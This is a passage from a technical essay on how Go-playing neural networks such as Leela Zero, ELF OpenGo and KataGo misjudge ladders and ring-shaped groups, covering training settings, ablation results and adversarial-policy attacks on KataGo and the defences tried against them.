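A network that judges a ladder correctly without search has in some sense predicted a position dozens of moves away. It could do this by calculating the moves one after another in its layers, or by using a shortcut that gives the same answer.

The timing in Leela Zero suggests that the network uses a shortcut. A ladder takes about four moves, two by each player, to advance one point diagonally, so a breaker eight points away is about 30 moves ahead. The first five blocks contain only ten convolutional layers, too few to work through the ladder at one move per layer. Checking the diagonal for a stone is much quicker and gives the right answer whenever a single stone decides the ladder. It should be less reliable when the outcome depends on several stones, or on a move that breaks one ladder while starting another.

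*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, compared how much information about ladders two 10-block networks contained. One was purely convolutional, like a smaller ELF OpenGo. The other included three transformer blocks, which use attention to let every point on the board draw information from every other point in a single step. The team trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, not on self-play.

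They then collected 1.66 million ladder positions from the human games, with the chased stones escaping in half of them. They froze the trained networks, added a new output to each, and trained only that output to predict whether the stones would escape. The output should succeed only if the frozen network already carries the necessary information. On 166,500 separate test positions, the convolutional network reached 59.15% accuracy and the one with transformer blocks reached 80.01%.

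The difference is far larger than the sampling error of about a quarter of a percentage point. It supports the view that convolution makes ladders harder to learn. The convolutional network's 10 blocks have a reach of 21 points, enough to cross the board, so reach alone can't explain its lower score. A direct connection between distant points seems to make it easier to learn how they are related.

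The convolutional network's 59% is hard to interpret because Ju and colleagues had the network output a number between −1 and 1 and counted anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong. Random guesses outside that middle range would score 50%, but a network whose outputs always had the correct sign could score much less if many of them fell inside it. Some of the 41% of failures may therefore be uncertain answers rather than confident wrong ones, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

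These results may not carry over to self-play, either. Strong human players usually read a ladder before starting it, so their games contain fewer of the mistakes that would teach a network what happens when a ladder fails. The network may also predict accurately without calculating the moves. In one example from Ju and colleagues, the attention from a key point falls on the chased stones and on the distant stone they can connect to. This pattern is equally consistent with calculating the moves and with using a shortcut along the diagonal.

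Transformer blocks reduce the problem, but even the better network gets one ladder in five wrong. They also do not fix every weakness of this kind, since FAR AI found that a Go program built entirely on a transformer remained vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

### Supplying the answer as an input

The original AlphaGo used separate code to determine the outcome of ladders. AlphaGo Zero and its imitators dropped such aids. Wu later designed KataGo so that its network did not have to work ladders out itself.

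KataGo's network receives 18 grids of yes-or-no information about the board, and four of them concern ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks the moves that would catch an opponent's stones in a ladder. A conventional routine fills in these grids by reading out the ladders, which is easy because nearly all the moves are forced.

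In the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu, who posts as lightvector, explained that the network must still learn how to use the information in these inputs and how much weight to give it. A group that can't escape may still be useful, for example if running with it gains a valuable move elsewhere.

The inputs also remove the need to search the ladder again in each variation, because the program computes them for every position that the network evaluates. Wu reports that, as far as he can tell, the version with ladder inputs never misplays common ladders. Sigaty tested a 15-block KataGo network on the position where Leela Zero's network 266 missed the escape for 1.3 million rollouts. The KataGo network found the right plan within 252 rollouts and spent only three on the losing move.

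The KataGo paper gives a rough idea of how much such inputs help. Wu trained a version without any of the game-specific inputs and without two small optimizations for the end of the game. After about two days of training, it was 161 Elo points weaker than the full version, and he estimated that it would need 1.55 times as much training to catch up. The removed inputs also included information about liberties and about groups that are certain to survive, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder inputs.

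KataGo's network also has a more general way to relate distant parts of the board. At a few places in the network, a global pooling layer calculates the average and maximum of certain channels over the whole board and passes the results to every point. Removing global pooling lowered KataGo's strength by 176 Elo points in the same set of experiments. Global pooling can signal that a certain kind of stone exists somewhere, but the average and maximum don't show where it is, and the outcome of a ladder depends on the exact location. This is probably why KataGo also benefits from separate ladder inputs.

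Wu found that the ladder inputs made his program weaker in the occasional position where the right plan is to chase stones in a ladder that doesn't work. The chase can be right because the forcing moves along the way help to kill another group on the far side of the board. A contributor to MikeKyle's thread on ladder blindness recalls that Lee Sedol once played out a failed ladder to his advantage. Once the input shows that the ladder fails, the program puts less effort into reading it, while a program without that information may read on and find the benefit.

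Wu accepted the tradeoff because he estimated that ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common. That's sensible for a program that aims to win as many games as possible. But it moves the weakness to rarer positions, where match results would be even less likely to reveal it.

KataGo still used ladder inputs in February 2023. The release notes for version 1.12.4, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, list a fix to the input that records the earlier ladder status of stones. An error in that input could affect the training games. KataGo's training site asked volunteers to upgrade so that the project could start using a new network design.

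In mid-2026, KataGo introduced networks based on transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei switched to the strongest of them and reported fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The announcement doesn't mention ladders or the network's inputs. The new networks probably still receive the ladder grids, since changing a network's layers doesn't require changing its inputs, and the errors that remained in Ju and colleagues' test would be a good reason to keep the grids. Checking the current input code would settle the question.

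## What changed when the training settings changed

KataGo's ladder inputs changed what the network had to learn for itself, whereas Tian and colleagues kept ELF OpenGo's inputs the same and varied its training and search settings. Only two of their experiments compare whole training runs. Two others vary the search settings for a finished network, and the rest of their evidence consists of faults they found and fixed while building the system.

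### Three exploration constants

The exploration constant, c_puct, affects training as well as search. Suppose a search divides 1,600 rollouts between two moves. The policy gives the first move a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The second move's average value is 0.2 lower, so its chance of winning is 10 percentage points lower. The selection rule then gives the second move roughly the following number of rollouts.

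| c_puct | Rollouts for the second move | Share of all rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 25 | 1.5% |
| 5.0 | 62 | 3.9% |

The last column matters because the share of rollouts is also the policy's training target. All three settings lower the second move's probability from 10%, but under the lowest setting it ends up about an eighth as high as under the highest. A low setting saves computation if the search's evaluation of the move is correct, but if the evaluation is wrong, it trains the network away from a good move early. A high setting uses more rollouts on poor moves, which leaves fewer for reading deeply.

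Facebook's team trained networks with these three values in shortened runs of up to 500,000 minibatches, cutting the learning rate tenfold after 290,000. Judged by win rate against the prototype, 1.5 was clearly the best of the three. All the networks were still weak by ELF OpenGo's standards. The plotted win rates reach only about 15%, a deficit of 300 Elo points.

This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence that training depends on a setting DeepMind left unstated. Neighbouring values in the experiment differ by a factor of about three, so it can't show whether a difference as small as that between KataGo's 1.1 and the 1.5 in Braun's chess program matters. The paper reports one curve per value and mentions no repeated runs.

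Tian and colleagues also don't say which c_puct each network used in its test games. If each kept its training value, the results reflect both how well the network was trained and how well it searched during the match. Playing all the test games at a c_puct of 1.5 would separate the two.

### Twelve hours of training with and without the gate

The other planned comparison tested AlphaZero's training procedure against AlphaGo Zero's. The team trained a small network of 5 blocks and 64 filters from scratch with each procedure for 12 hours, then played the two networks against each other. The AlphaZero-style network won 100–0. (In their slides, Tian and colleagues say that this result came after a day of training.)

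The score partly reflects how much self-play and training each procedure completed in the same time. With AlphaGo Zero's gate, training stops after every 1,000 minibatches until the self-play machines have supplied more games, and those machines abandon their unfinished games whenever a new network passes. AlphaZero's procedure avoids both delays. On Facebook's hardware, this produced more than five times as many self-play games in the same time and about 1.5 times as many games per minibatch, which implies over three times as many minibatches. If the gains were similar for the small networks, the winner had trained for more than three times as many minibatches on five times as many games, which could explain a 100–0 score this early in training.

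Tian and colleagues expected AlphaZero's procedure to win because of its higher throughput, so the result fits their hypothesis. It also helps anyone choosing between the two procedures with a fixed amount of hardware and time. But it doesn't show whether the gate itself helps or harms learning. Testing that would require training both networks with the same number of games and minibatches.

The final score also does not show which procedure trains more steadily. The gate keeps a weakened checkpoint from generating training games, so it might reduce swings in strength even while it slows progress. The team would have had to track the strength of both networks throughout training to find out.

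### Settings that changed only during play

One of these settings is the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that keeps parallel rollouts from all following the same path. It lowers the average value of each move on a path until the rollout there returns its result. With a constant of 1, an unfinished rollout counts as one lost game.

The team tested seven values on the prototype by playing each against the default of 1. The Elo column follows from the win rates.

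| Virtual loss | Win rate against the default | Elo difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 22% | −220 |
| 0.2 | 37% | −92 |
| 0.5 | 49% | −7 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.0 | 32% | −131 |
| 3.0 | 36% | −100 |
| 5.0 | 30% | −147 |

The default is a reasonable choice, and 0.5 is about as good. The paper doesn't give the number of games, so the higher score for 3.0 than for 2.0 may be chance. The best value may also depend on the length of the search. In Braun's chess program, running 16 rollouts at once instead of one lowered its strength by about 235 Elo points at 100 rollouts per move, but by only 45 at 1,000, a drop within the margin of error.

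The team also played the final model against itself, giving one side twice as many rollouts. Across searches of 800 to 25,600 rollouts, the side with more rollouts won 80–90% of games as White and 55–75% as Black. Black benefited less from the extra rollouts as searches got longer, and its win rate fell close to 50%. Tian and colleagues interpret this as a ceiling on the model's skill as Black and suggest that the 7.5-point komi may be responsible.

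White's advantage can be separated from the effect of the extra rollouts. The slides give the player with twice the rollouts a win rate of about 85% as White and 65% as Black, which correspond to leads of 301 and 108 Elo points. If White's advantage raises the first lead and lowers the second by the same amount, doubling the rollouts adds about 204 points and playing White adds about 97. The 204-point estimate agrees with the gain of roughly 200 points that the team found when it repeated the test with the prototype and final model as opponents. A 97-point advantage means that White would win about 64% of games with equal rollouts.

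By the same calculation, extra search still helped Black at its apparent ceiling, but only enough to offset the komi. If White's win rate with doubled rollouts was still 85% when Black's had fallen to 50%, doubling the rollouts and playing White were each worth about 150 Elo points.

These experiments measure how a finished network plays, and the best setting for playing can be a poor one for training. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, changes to the selection rule can disrupt training even when they make a program stronger in matches. Braun found a similar conflict when he let his program choose how many rollouts to use for each position. With about the same average amount of computation, its move choices came closer to those of a deep search, but networks trained this way were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable ones.

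Longer searches during training give better policy targets, but they also reduce the number of games the same hardware can finish, and each game provides only one result for the value to learn from. KataGo's training system initially used 600 rollouts on a random quarter of turns and 100 on the others, and it recorded only the longer searches for training. It learned faster with this mix than with any of five fixed settings between 100 and 600. Braun tried a version of this method in chess and dropped it. Chess games are shorter, so finished games were less scarce, and the short searches used 43% of the search budget without providing main policy targets.

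Very short searches can weaken training in another way. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) applies the method to a Nordic board game with unequal sides and describes the number of rollouts as the most critical setting. Using fewer than 128 rollouts per move worsened both the search and the policy targets. ELF OpenGo used far more, at 1,600 per move, though a threshold from a small game on two GPUs may not apply to Go.

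### Averages that lagged behind the network

One fault in ELF OpenGo's training came from batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. The network computes both from each minibatch during training but needs stored values during play. Most software stores a running average over recent minibatches.

The weights keep changing, so a running average mixes in signals from older versions of the network. Facebook's team found these stored values were often out of date and made the network perform worse. The checkpoint that generated self-play games was in effect a slightly degraded copy of the trained network.

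To fix this, the team ran the network on 50 minibatches after every 1,000 minibatches of training and stored the plain average of the results. Tian and colleagues report noticeably better and more consistent performance but give no figures. They also added support for the method to PyTorch, the software library they used for training.

Braun's chess program had a different fault with a similar effect. His system converted each new network into a faster form for self-play. The conversion software reported success, but the converted network gave very different move probabilities. On 516 test positions, they diverged from the original network's by an average of 1.05, compared with 0.0012 after the repair. In both programs, the training loss alone wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it is calculated on the network before the change.

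### How early resignations narrowed the training data

Early in ELF OpenGo's main run, a bias toward White led Black to resign too soon. This bias could reinforce itself because games that Black might still have won were stored in the replay buffer as White wins and then used for training.

ELF OpenGo adjusts its resignation threshold so that about 5% of resignations are mistaken. According to the slides, this adjustment lags behind the network. They describe a large buffer as the key to solving the problem, while the paper credits sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins. The team reports no run without either measure, so their separate effects are unknown.

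Equal sampling probably introduces an error of its own, though a much smaller one than it prevents. If White wins about 64% of even games, as the rollout experiment suggests, training on equal numbers of White and Black wins makes the network's estimate of White's chances too low at the start of the game.

KataGo avoids false resignations by playing every self-play game to the end. When one side's estimated chance of winning stays below 5% for five turns, the program searches less and records fewer positions, so hopeless endings take up little compute or training data. Braun kept resignation but exempted 20% of games from it. The system allows a resignation threshold only if those games show, with 95% confidence, that at most 2.5% of resignations would give up a draw or a win.

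The Tablut experiment also became lopsided, though its report doesn't attribute this to resignation. Until iteration 75 of 100, the program won roughly 70–80% of games against its earlier checkpoints whichever side it played. By the end, it won 86% as the attacker but only 52% as the defender. Forgetting may have weakened its defence. Newer checkpoints with a stronger attack may also have joined the pool of opponents, which would lower the defender's win rate even if its play stayed the same.

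### When games are scarce

AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength with about seven self-play games per minibatch, using minibatches of the same size as Facebook's. The trouble that Facebook's team had with well under ten games per minibatch therefore doesn't reflect a general limit.

Games per minibatch is also misleading when programs use minibatches of different sizes. The table shows how many training positions each program drew for every game it generated. A program that draws more positions per game relies more heavily on each game's result.

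| Program | Positions drawn per self-play game |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 137 |
| ELF OpenGo | 158 |
| ELF OpenGo at ten games per minibatch | 205 |
| KataGo | 227 |
| Braun's chess program | 257 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 293 |

KataGo, Braun's program and AlphaGo Zero all drew more positions per game than ELF OpenGo would have at the ratio of ten. Braun also tested this setting in short runs, where drawing each position four, six or eight times on average produced networks of similar strength. ELF OpenGo's problem at low ratios was probably real, but it must have depended on something else in the system.

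An informal test of KataGo provides some support for the team's diagnosis of overfitting. The test used 600 rollouts on every turn, which produced fewer games, and the network overfitted badly until Wu doubled the amount of recent data available for training.

*SkyNet* (2026), which describes a self-play system for games with hidden information, reports a more dramatic case, in which win rates swung between 25% and 87.5% with four games per iteration. The swings disappeared with 32 games per iteration, but the researchers had also added a pool of opponents and a schedule for the length of the search. Some of the original variation may have been match noise. Both extremes are multiples of one eighth, which would be consistent with eight-game matches. In matches that short, the measured win rate of a program that truly wins 50% of its games has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

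Games are scarcest at the start of training. Facebook's team set the minimum of 10,000 stored games because the network otherwise often overfitted to the first few that arrived. At 200 moves per game, the minimum is about 2 million positions. KataGo starts with a window of 250,000 positions and expands it to about 22 million as training continues. The small window quickly discards the nearly random early games. Wu also uses a third of the normal learning rate at first, which may help the network tolerate the smaller sample.

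### The policy loss divided by 362

ELF OpenGo's largest reported failure was an accident. During development, the team multiplied the policy part of the loss by 1/362, where 362 is the number of possible moves:

J(θ) = (V − z)² − (1/362) πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The network still learned to judge positions, but the signal that taught it which moves to consider was 362 times weaker. The penalty on large weights stayed the same, so it became 362 times stronger relative to that signal. The program reached amateur dan level, the level of a strong club player, and then improved extremely slowly. It was about 2 dan, according to the slides.

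Tian and colleagues conclude that tree search guided only by a value estimate can reach only a fairly low level of play in Go. The accident is weak evidence for this because the network still had a policy, and training continued to update it. The program might also have kept improving with much more time. The failure does show that the balance between the two parts of the loss can have a very large effect, at least when it is wrong by a factor of hundreds. An effect this large is unlikely to be chance, even in a single uncontrolled run.

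In their slides, Tian and colleagues present the accident as a sign that training is "quite stable", since the program still became a decent player. They add on the same slide that training worked a third of the time when the positions in each minibatch were strongly correlated. Training could succeed despite serious faults, but not reliably or without losing strength.

### What KataGo changed

KataGo handles new networks differently from ELF OpenGo. KataGo saves a snapshot of its weights about every 250,000 training positions. After every four snapshots, it creates a candidate network from a weighted average of recent ones. Averaging should cancel some of the random changes in the weights between updates, and those changes may be one source of ELF OpenGo's swings in strength.

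Each KataGo candidate must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current self-play network. This gate is much easier to pass than AlphaGo Zero's. A candidate as strong as the current network passes KataGo's gate about 53% of the time but AlphaGo Zero's only 2%. A candidate 50 Elo points weaker passes KataGo's about 2% of the time. The gate therefore blocks clearly weaker candidates without requiring clear improvement, but it can't detect a network that has become weaker only against other opponents.

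Besides the move and the winner, KataGo's network learns to predict the opponent's next move, the final score and who will own each point of the board. In Wu's example of why ownership helps, a program loses because it misjudged one corner. It could learn from the result only that something went wrong, but the ownership target identifies the corner.

Wu explains in his blog post *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that testing each idea properly required at least part of a self-play run. He removed one component at a time in runs of about two days and rated all the networks together using about 147,000 games. The last column estimates how much more training each reduced version would need to match the full one.

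| Removed component | Loss in Elo | Training needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed long and short searches | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration and cleaned policy targets | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Ownership and score predictions | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Game-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 times |

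The method in the second row gives unlikely moves a minimum number of rollouts. If a move turns out to be poor, the program removes those extra rollouts from the policy target, so the network isn't trained to imitate this exploration.

Multiplying the factors gives a total speedup of about 9.1. This assumes the components work independently, and Wu didn't test this by removing several at once. He thinks the true figure is higher because some benefits were still growing when the runs ended. The large number of games makes the ratings precise for these networks, but each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could come from luck in training.

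These are the most systematic comparisons of training components in this group of Go programs, but they measure learning speed. Wu didn't remove the gate or the weight averaging, the two choices most directly related to stability, so KataGo's success can't show that either would have steadied ELF OpenGo.

### Adjusting settings during training

The slides end with the question of whether training a population of networks might be more stable. Wu, Wei and Wu (2020) tested such a method on Go in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*. (Neither Wu is KataGo's David Wu.) They trained 16 networks at once and adjusted the learning rate and the weight of the value loss relative to the policy loss during training.

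In each iteration, the networks play each other in random pairs, and all of them train on all the games. A tournament then ranks them. The bottom three receive copies of the top three's weights and settings, and the system multiplies the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.2. Self-play takes no more computation than it would for a single network, because the 16 networks share the usual number of games. Training takes 16 times as much, but self-play accounts for most of the computation in systems like ELF OpenGo.

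For comparison, the researchers also trained eight ordinary networks on a 9-by-9 board with fixed schedules. The best one gave the value loss twice the usual weight and cut the learning rate halfway through training. Networks that gave the value loss half the usual weight did worst. The population moved toward similar settings without guidance. Its average learning rate fell from 0.02 to between 0.002 and 0.003, and its value weight rose from 1 to about 7.5 before settling between 2 and 4. Its best member beat most of the fixed networks at most stages.

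ELF OpenGo's training accidentally divided the policy loss by 362, which has nearly the same effect on the balance between the two losses as multiplying the value loss by 362. Moderate increases in the value weight helped on the small board, so the accident shows only that an extreme imbalance is harmful.

On the full-size board, Wu and colleagues started from a network with 20 blocks of 256 filters, the same size as ELF OpenGo's final model. The starting network had stopped improving and won 47% of its games against that model. Its win rate rose to 71.2% after 30 iterations of population training and 74.0% after 92, a total gain of about 200 Elo points. The original network didn't improve in 100 more iterations of ordinary training.

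That gain challenges the claim in Facebook's slides that network size almost always limits training, because a network of nearly identical design became much stronger without getting bigger. KataGo used a 20-block network to beat ELF OpenGo, which also counts against the claim, although KataGo's inputs and global pooling make the comparison less direct.

It's less clear which part of the population method helped. The researchers raised the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001 at the start, trained 16 networks instead of one, chose the strongest, and had different networks play each other. They tested simpler versions, which didn't adjust the settings, only on the small board, where the full method did better. More varied games may have helped on the full-size board, as one would expect if ELF OpenGo's late instability came from games that were too similar.

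### Which sensitivities the experiments show

Among ELF OpenGo's own settings, the evidence of an effect is strongest for the exploration constant, because the team changed it on purpose and trained a network with each value. Controlled 9-by-9 runs show that the balance of the loss also has an effect, and Facebook's accident suggests that the effect is much larger when the balance is extreme. The 100–0 result shows that AlphaZero's procedure made faster progress on Facebook's hardware, but it does not show why.

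The reports of the batch normalization problem, the effect of early resignations, the need for ten games per minibatch and the minimum buffer size come from practical experience. The mechanisms are plausible, and KataGo's overfitting supports the general concern about scarce data. But nobody has published matched runs of ELF OpenGo with and without each fix, so the sizes of the effects are unknown.

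A Go program doesn't seem to need one exact set of training settings to become very strong. *Minigo* (2019) describes another reproduction of AlphaZero, which trained for ten days on 800 of Google's TPUs and then played evenly against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The paper also emphasizes the difficulty of understanding how the settings interacted. The textbook *Learning to Play* says that stable self-play required slow training, many games and considerable tuning.

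Stability is harder to judge because most of these experiments report strength or learning speed, not how much strength varied between checkpoints or repeated runs. The 9-by-9 study trained two pairs of networks with identical settings, which could have provided an estimate of the variation between runs, but its text doesn't compare them.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) avoids some of the difficulties of relative ratings by using Connect Four, a game small enough for a solver to identify the perfect moves. Across three training runs from different random starts, standard AlphaZero learned to play well but repeatedly gave up a winning position, so it hadn't reliably learned the few moves needed to keep the win. Its policy loss fell quickly and then kept oscillating, perhaps because its training targets changed with its own play.

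## Attacks designed to find the remaining weaknesses

Full-size Go has no solver like the one for Connect Four, so researchers can't find a Go program's mistakes by comparing its moves with perfect play. They can instead train an opponent to beat one fixed program. The opponent learns to reach positions that the program misjudges, even if it has to play terrible moves to get there. Self-play can miss these positions because both sides misjudge them, and ordinary matches can miss them because both sides try to play good Go.

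Wang, Gleave and colleagues applied this method to KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The paper's first version, from 2022, described an attack based on passing. A revision added the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring-shaped group.

### Training an opponent against one program

In a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It can run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone can with an open program, but it can't access the network's weights, which stay fixed throughout.

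The attacker trains much as KataGo does, except that it plays against KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own turns. When it searches, it uses KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. It can therefore choose a move that a good player would easily refute, as long as KataGo is unlikely to find the refutation.

A network with random weights would lose every game to a strong program and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against early KataGo checkpoints without search, then moved it to later checkpoints and longer searches. The attacker's network has only 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest network it faced.

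The passing attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. The computer rules leave stray stones on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so this attack is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays Go.

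Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. This stopped the attack but created a new weakness, because KataGo had to move in some standoffs where passing was the only safe choice. Training a new attacker against the modified program produced the cyclic attack.

### How the cyclic attack works

1. The attacker builds a small group that KataGo can surround.
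2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones connect into a closed ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it before KataGo defends.

The ring is usually so large that its capture decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo still had a way to save the ring until move 189. They say that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.

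The table gives the attacker's results against the unmodified KataGo. The attacker used 600 rollouts per move.

| KataGo's rollouts per move | Attacker's wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The last two rates have margins of error of about 11 and 12 percentage points, but the attacker very likely wins more than half its games against an opponent that searches 125 times as long as ELF OpenGo did against the professionals. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

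The claim that KataGo is superhuman at these settings depends partly on ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues assume that the prototype would win at least 90% of games against the strongest human. They add the final model's reported 150-point lead over the prototype, then use matches between programs to compare that model with KataGo. The first two numbers are uncertain, and the calculation assumes that strength is transitive. But Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is more than 600 Elo points above the top human at only 512 rollouts, so an error of 100 or 200 points wouldn't change the conclusion.

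According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues used a method similar to the KataGo attack against a copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy made 800 rollouts per move.

### Why a longer search doesn't solve it

A longer search does help. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 rollouts, had missed its last chance to save the game. With 500,000 rollouts, it found a winning move in eight of them. An early version of the attacker used a different method, capturing large groups while many single stones were also under threat. This beat KataGo when it played without search but almost never worked when it used 4,096 rollouts.

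Further training against longer searches taught the attacker to set deeper traps. In 25 games that an earlier version won against short searches, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it. In 25 games that the final version won against 10 million rollouts, the average was 8.4 moves.

Two extra moves can greatly increase the number of rollouts needed to find a capture. In the simple model used earlier for ladders, if each correct move receives 15% of the rollouts, reaching a capture six moves away takes about 100,000 rollouts, and reaching one eight moves away takes about 4.6 million.

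Some positions seem too hard for any practical search to solve. Wang and colleagues chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million rollouts per move, and gave KataGo 1 billion rollouts for each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

### Results against ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker against ELF OpenGo without training the attacker further. ELF OpenGo used its final model and 80,000 rollouts per move, with resignation turned off. The attacker won 5 of 142 games (3.5%). Under similar conditions, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 rollouts. These samples are too small to show which program is more vulnerable. The 95% confidence interval for the attacker's win rate against ELF OpenGo is roughly 1% to 8%.

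Five wins against ELF OpenGo are still remarkable because the attacker plays like a beginner in ordinary games. It also searched with the wrong model of its opponent, using KataGo's policy to predict every reply.

The low win rate may be due more to the attacker's limitations than to ELF OpenGo's resistance to the attack. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player suggests that the attacker had memorized specific sequences for setting up a ring against KataGo. Another program answers differently, so the sequence fails even if that program would have misjudged the finished ring.

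A person can adapt the cyclic attack to the opponent. Wang and colleagues report that people have used it to beat ELF OpenGo, but give no score or search size. These wins, which are separate from the attacker's five, support the view that ELF OpenGo has the same weakness, but they don't show how often it would lose to someone who knows the method.

The evidence for Leela Zero is more detailed. *Human games*, a page of FAR AI's game records, reports that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, won 6 of 9 games against it at 4,096 rollouts. He also won a game at 100,000 rollouts. He had studied the attacker's games beforehand but played without computer help.

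### Counting the same liberties twice

David Wu's hypothesis about why networks misjudge rings concerns liberties and eyes. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

In a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that networks learn something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up its eyes and liberties until the group ends. A large ring has no end, so the network counts the same eyes and liberties repeatedly and judges the group to be much safer than it is.

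Wu estimates that this method works for more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it miscounts a ring, the group is often safe. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that handles rings correctly.

Wu had also tested the networks of ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that they had great trouble with such groups, so he, at least, knew of the misjudgement before the attack. Wang and colleagues write that they learned of the weakness only after training the attacker. The attack revealed that an opponent could produce these rare positions in game after game.

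Their later experiments support part of Wu's explanation. They made pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The difference broke the ring but didn't change the best move or the safety of any group. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently, so the ring seems to cause the error.

A few channels in layer 26 of one network also differed strongly between the two positions. The study of ladders in Leela Zero replaced such signals, but here the researchers only compared them, so the channels may reflect the error rather than cause it. The experiment also doesn't show that the network counts anything repeatedly.

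A network can also judge a ring-shaped group dead when it is alive. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb for recognizing false eyes, which normally don't protect a group. On a ring, however, two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. Training a network simply to treat rings as weak would therefore replace some errors with others.

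### Training on the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning against KataGo when it used even a modest search. Researchers then trained new versions of the attacker against the improved networks. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, FAR AI, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

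| KataGo network | Rollouts per move | Retrained attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers also differed, so the higher win rates against later networks don't show that KataGo got worse. Wang and colleagues found that attacking the improved networks took more computation for each gain in win rate. Their retrained attacker was also worse against the older KataGo network, where its win rate at 4,096 rollouts fell from 97% to 56%. The networks share a general weakness, but the most effective way to exploit it varies between them.

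Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then can't capture back because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 rollouts, but it was less effective than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched longer.

They then tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself to keep its general skill.

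The final KataGo network usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but the next attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 rollouts. Another attacker, trained separately with less compute, won 81% at 512 rollouts but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore worked against this second attacker when KataGo searched for longer, but it didn't remove the weakness.

Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might make this method work. That's plausible, since KataGo needed fairly little computation to learn to resist each fixed attack, but their results don't show how many attacks would be enough.

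### Testing a network without convolution

If convolution caused the weakness, a network without it might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a 16-layer vision transformer, which relies on attention instead.

The transformer reached roughly the level of top professionals with 32,768 rollouts, and with 65,536 it won two of three games against professionals. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* attributes the one loss to the flying dagger opening. KataGo had trained on positions from this opening that Wu added by hand, but the transformer hadn't.

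The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 rollouts. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 rollouts. Pelrine also beat the program with a cyclic attack.

The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. Wu's counting hypothesis could still be right, because a transformer might learn a similar shortcut if it rarely leads to losses in self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, but they didn't test a strong program trained in a fundamentally different way.

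An attacker that won only 2.5% of games before retraining became very effective afterward, even against a much longer search. The 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo is therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker trained specifically against it would do.

The 56% result for May 2024 doesn't show how often KataGo's 2026 networks would lose, because they have had more training and some use transformers. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because the size of the ring, the eyes, the liberties and the neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways to cover by hand. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect a transformer alone to solve it.

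### Ladders and rings

| | Ladders | Large rings |
| --- | --- | --- |
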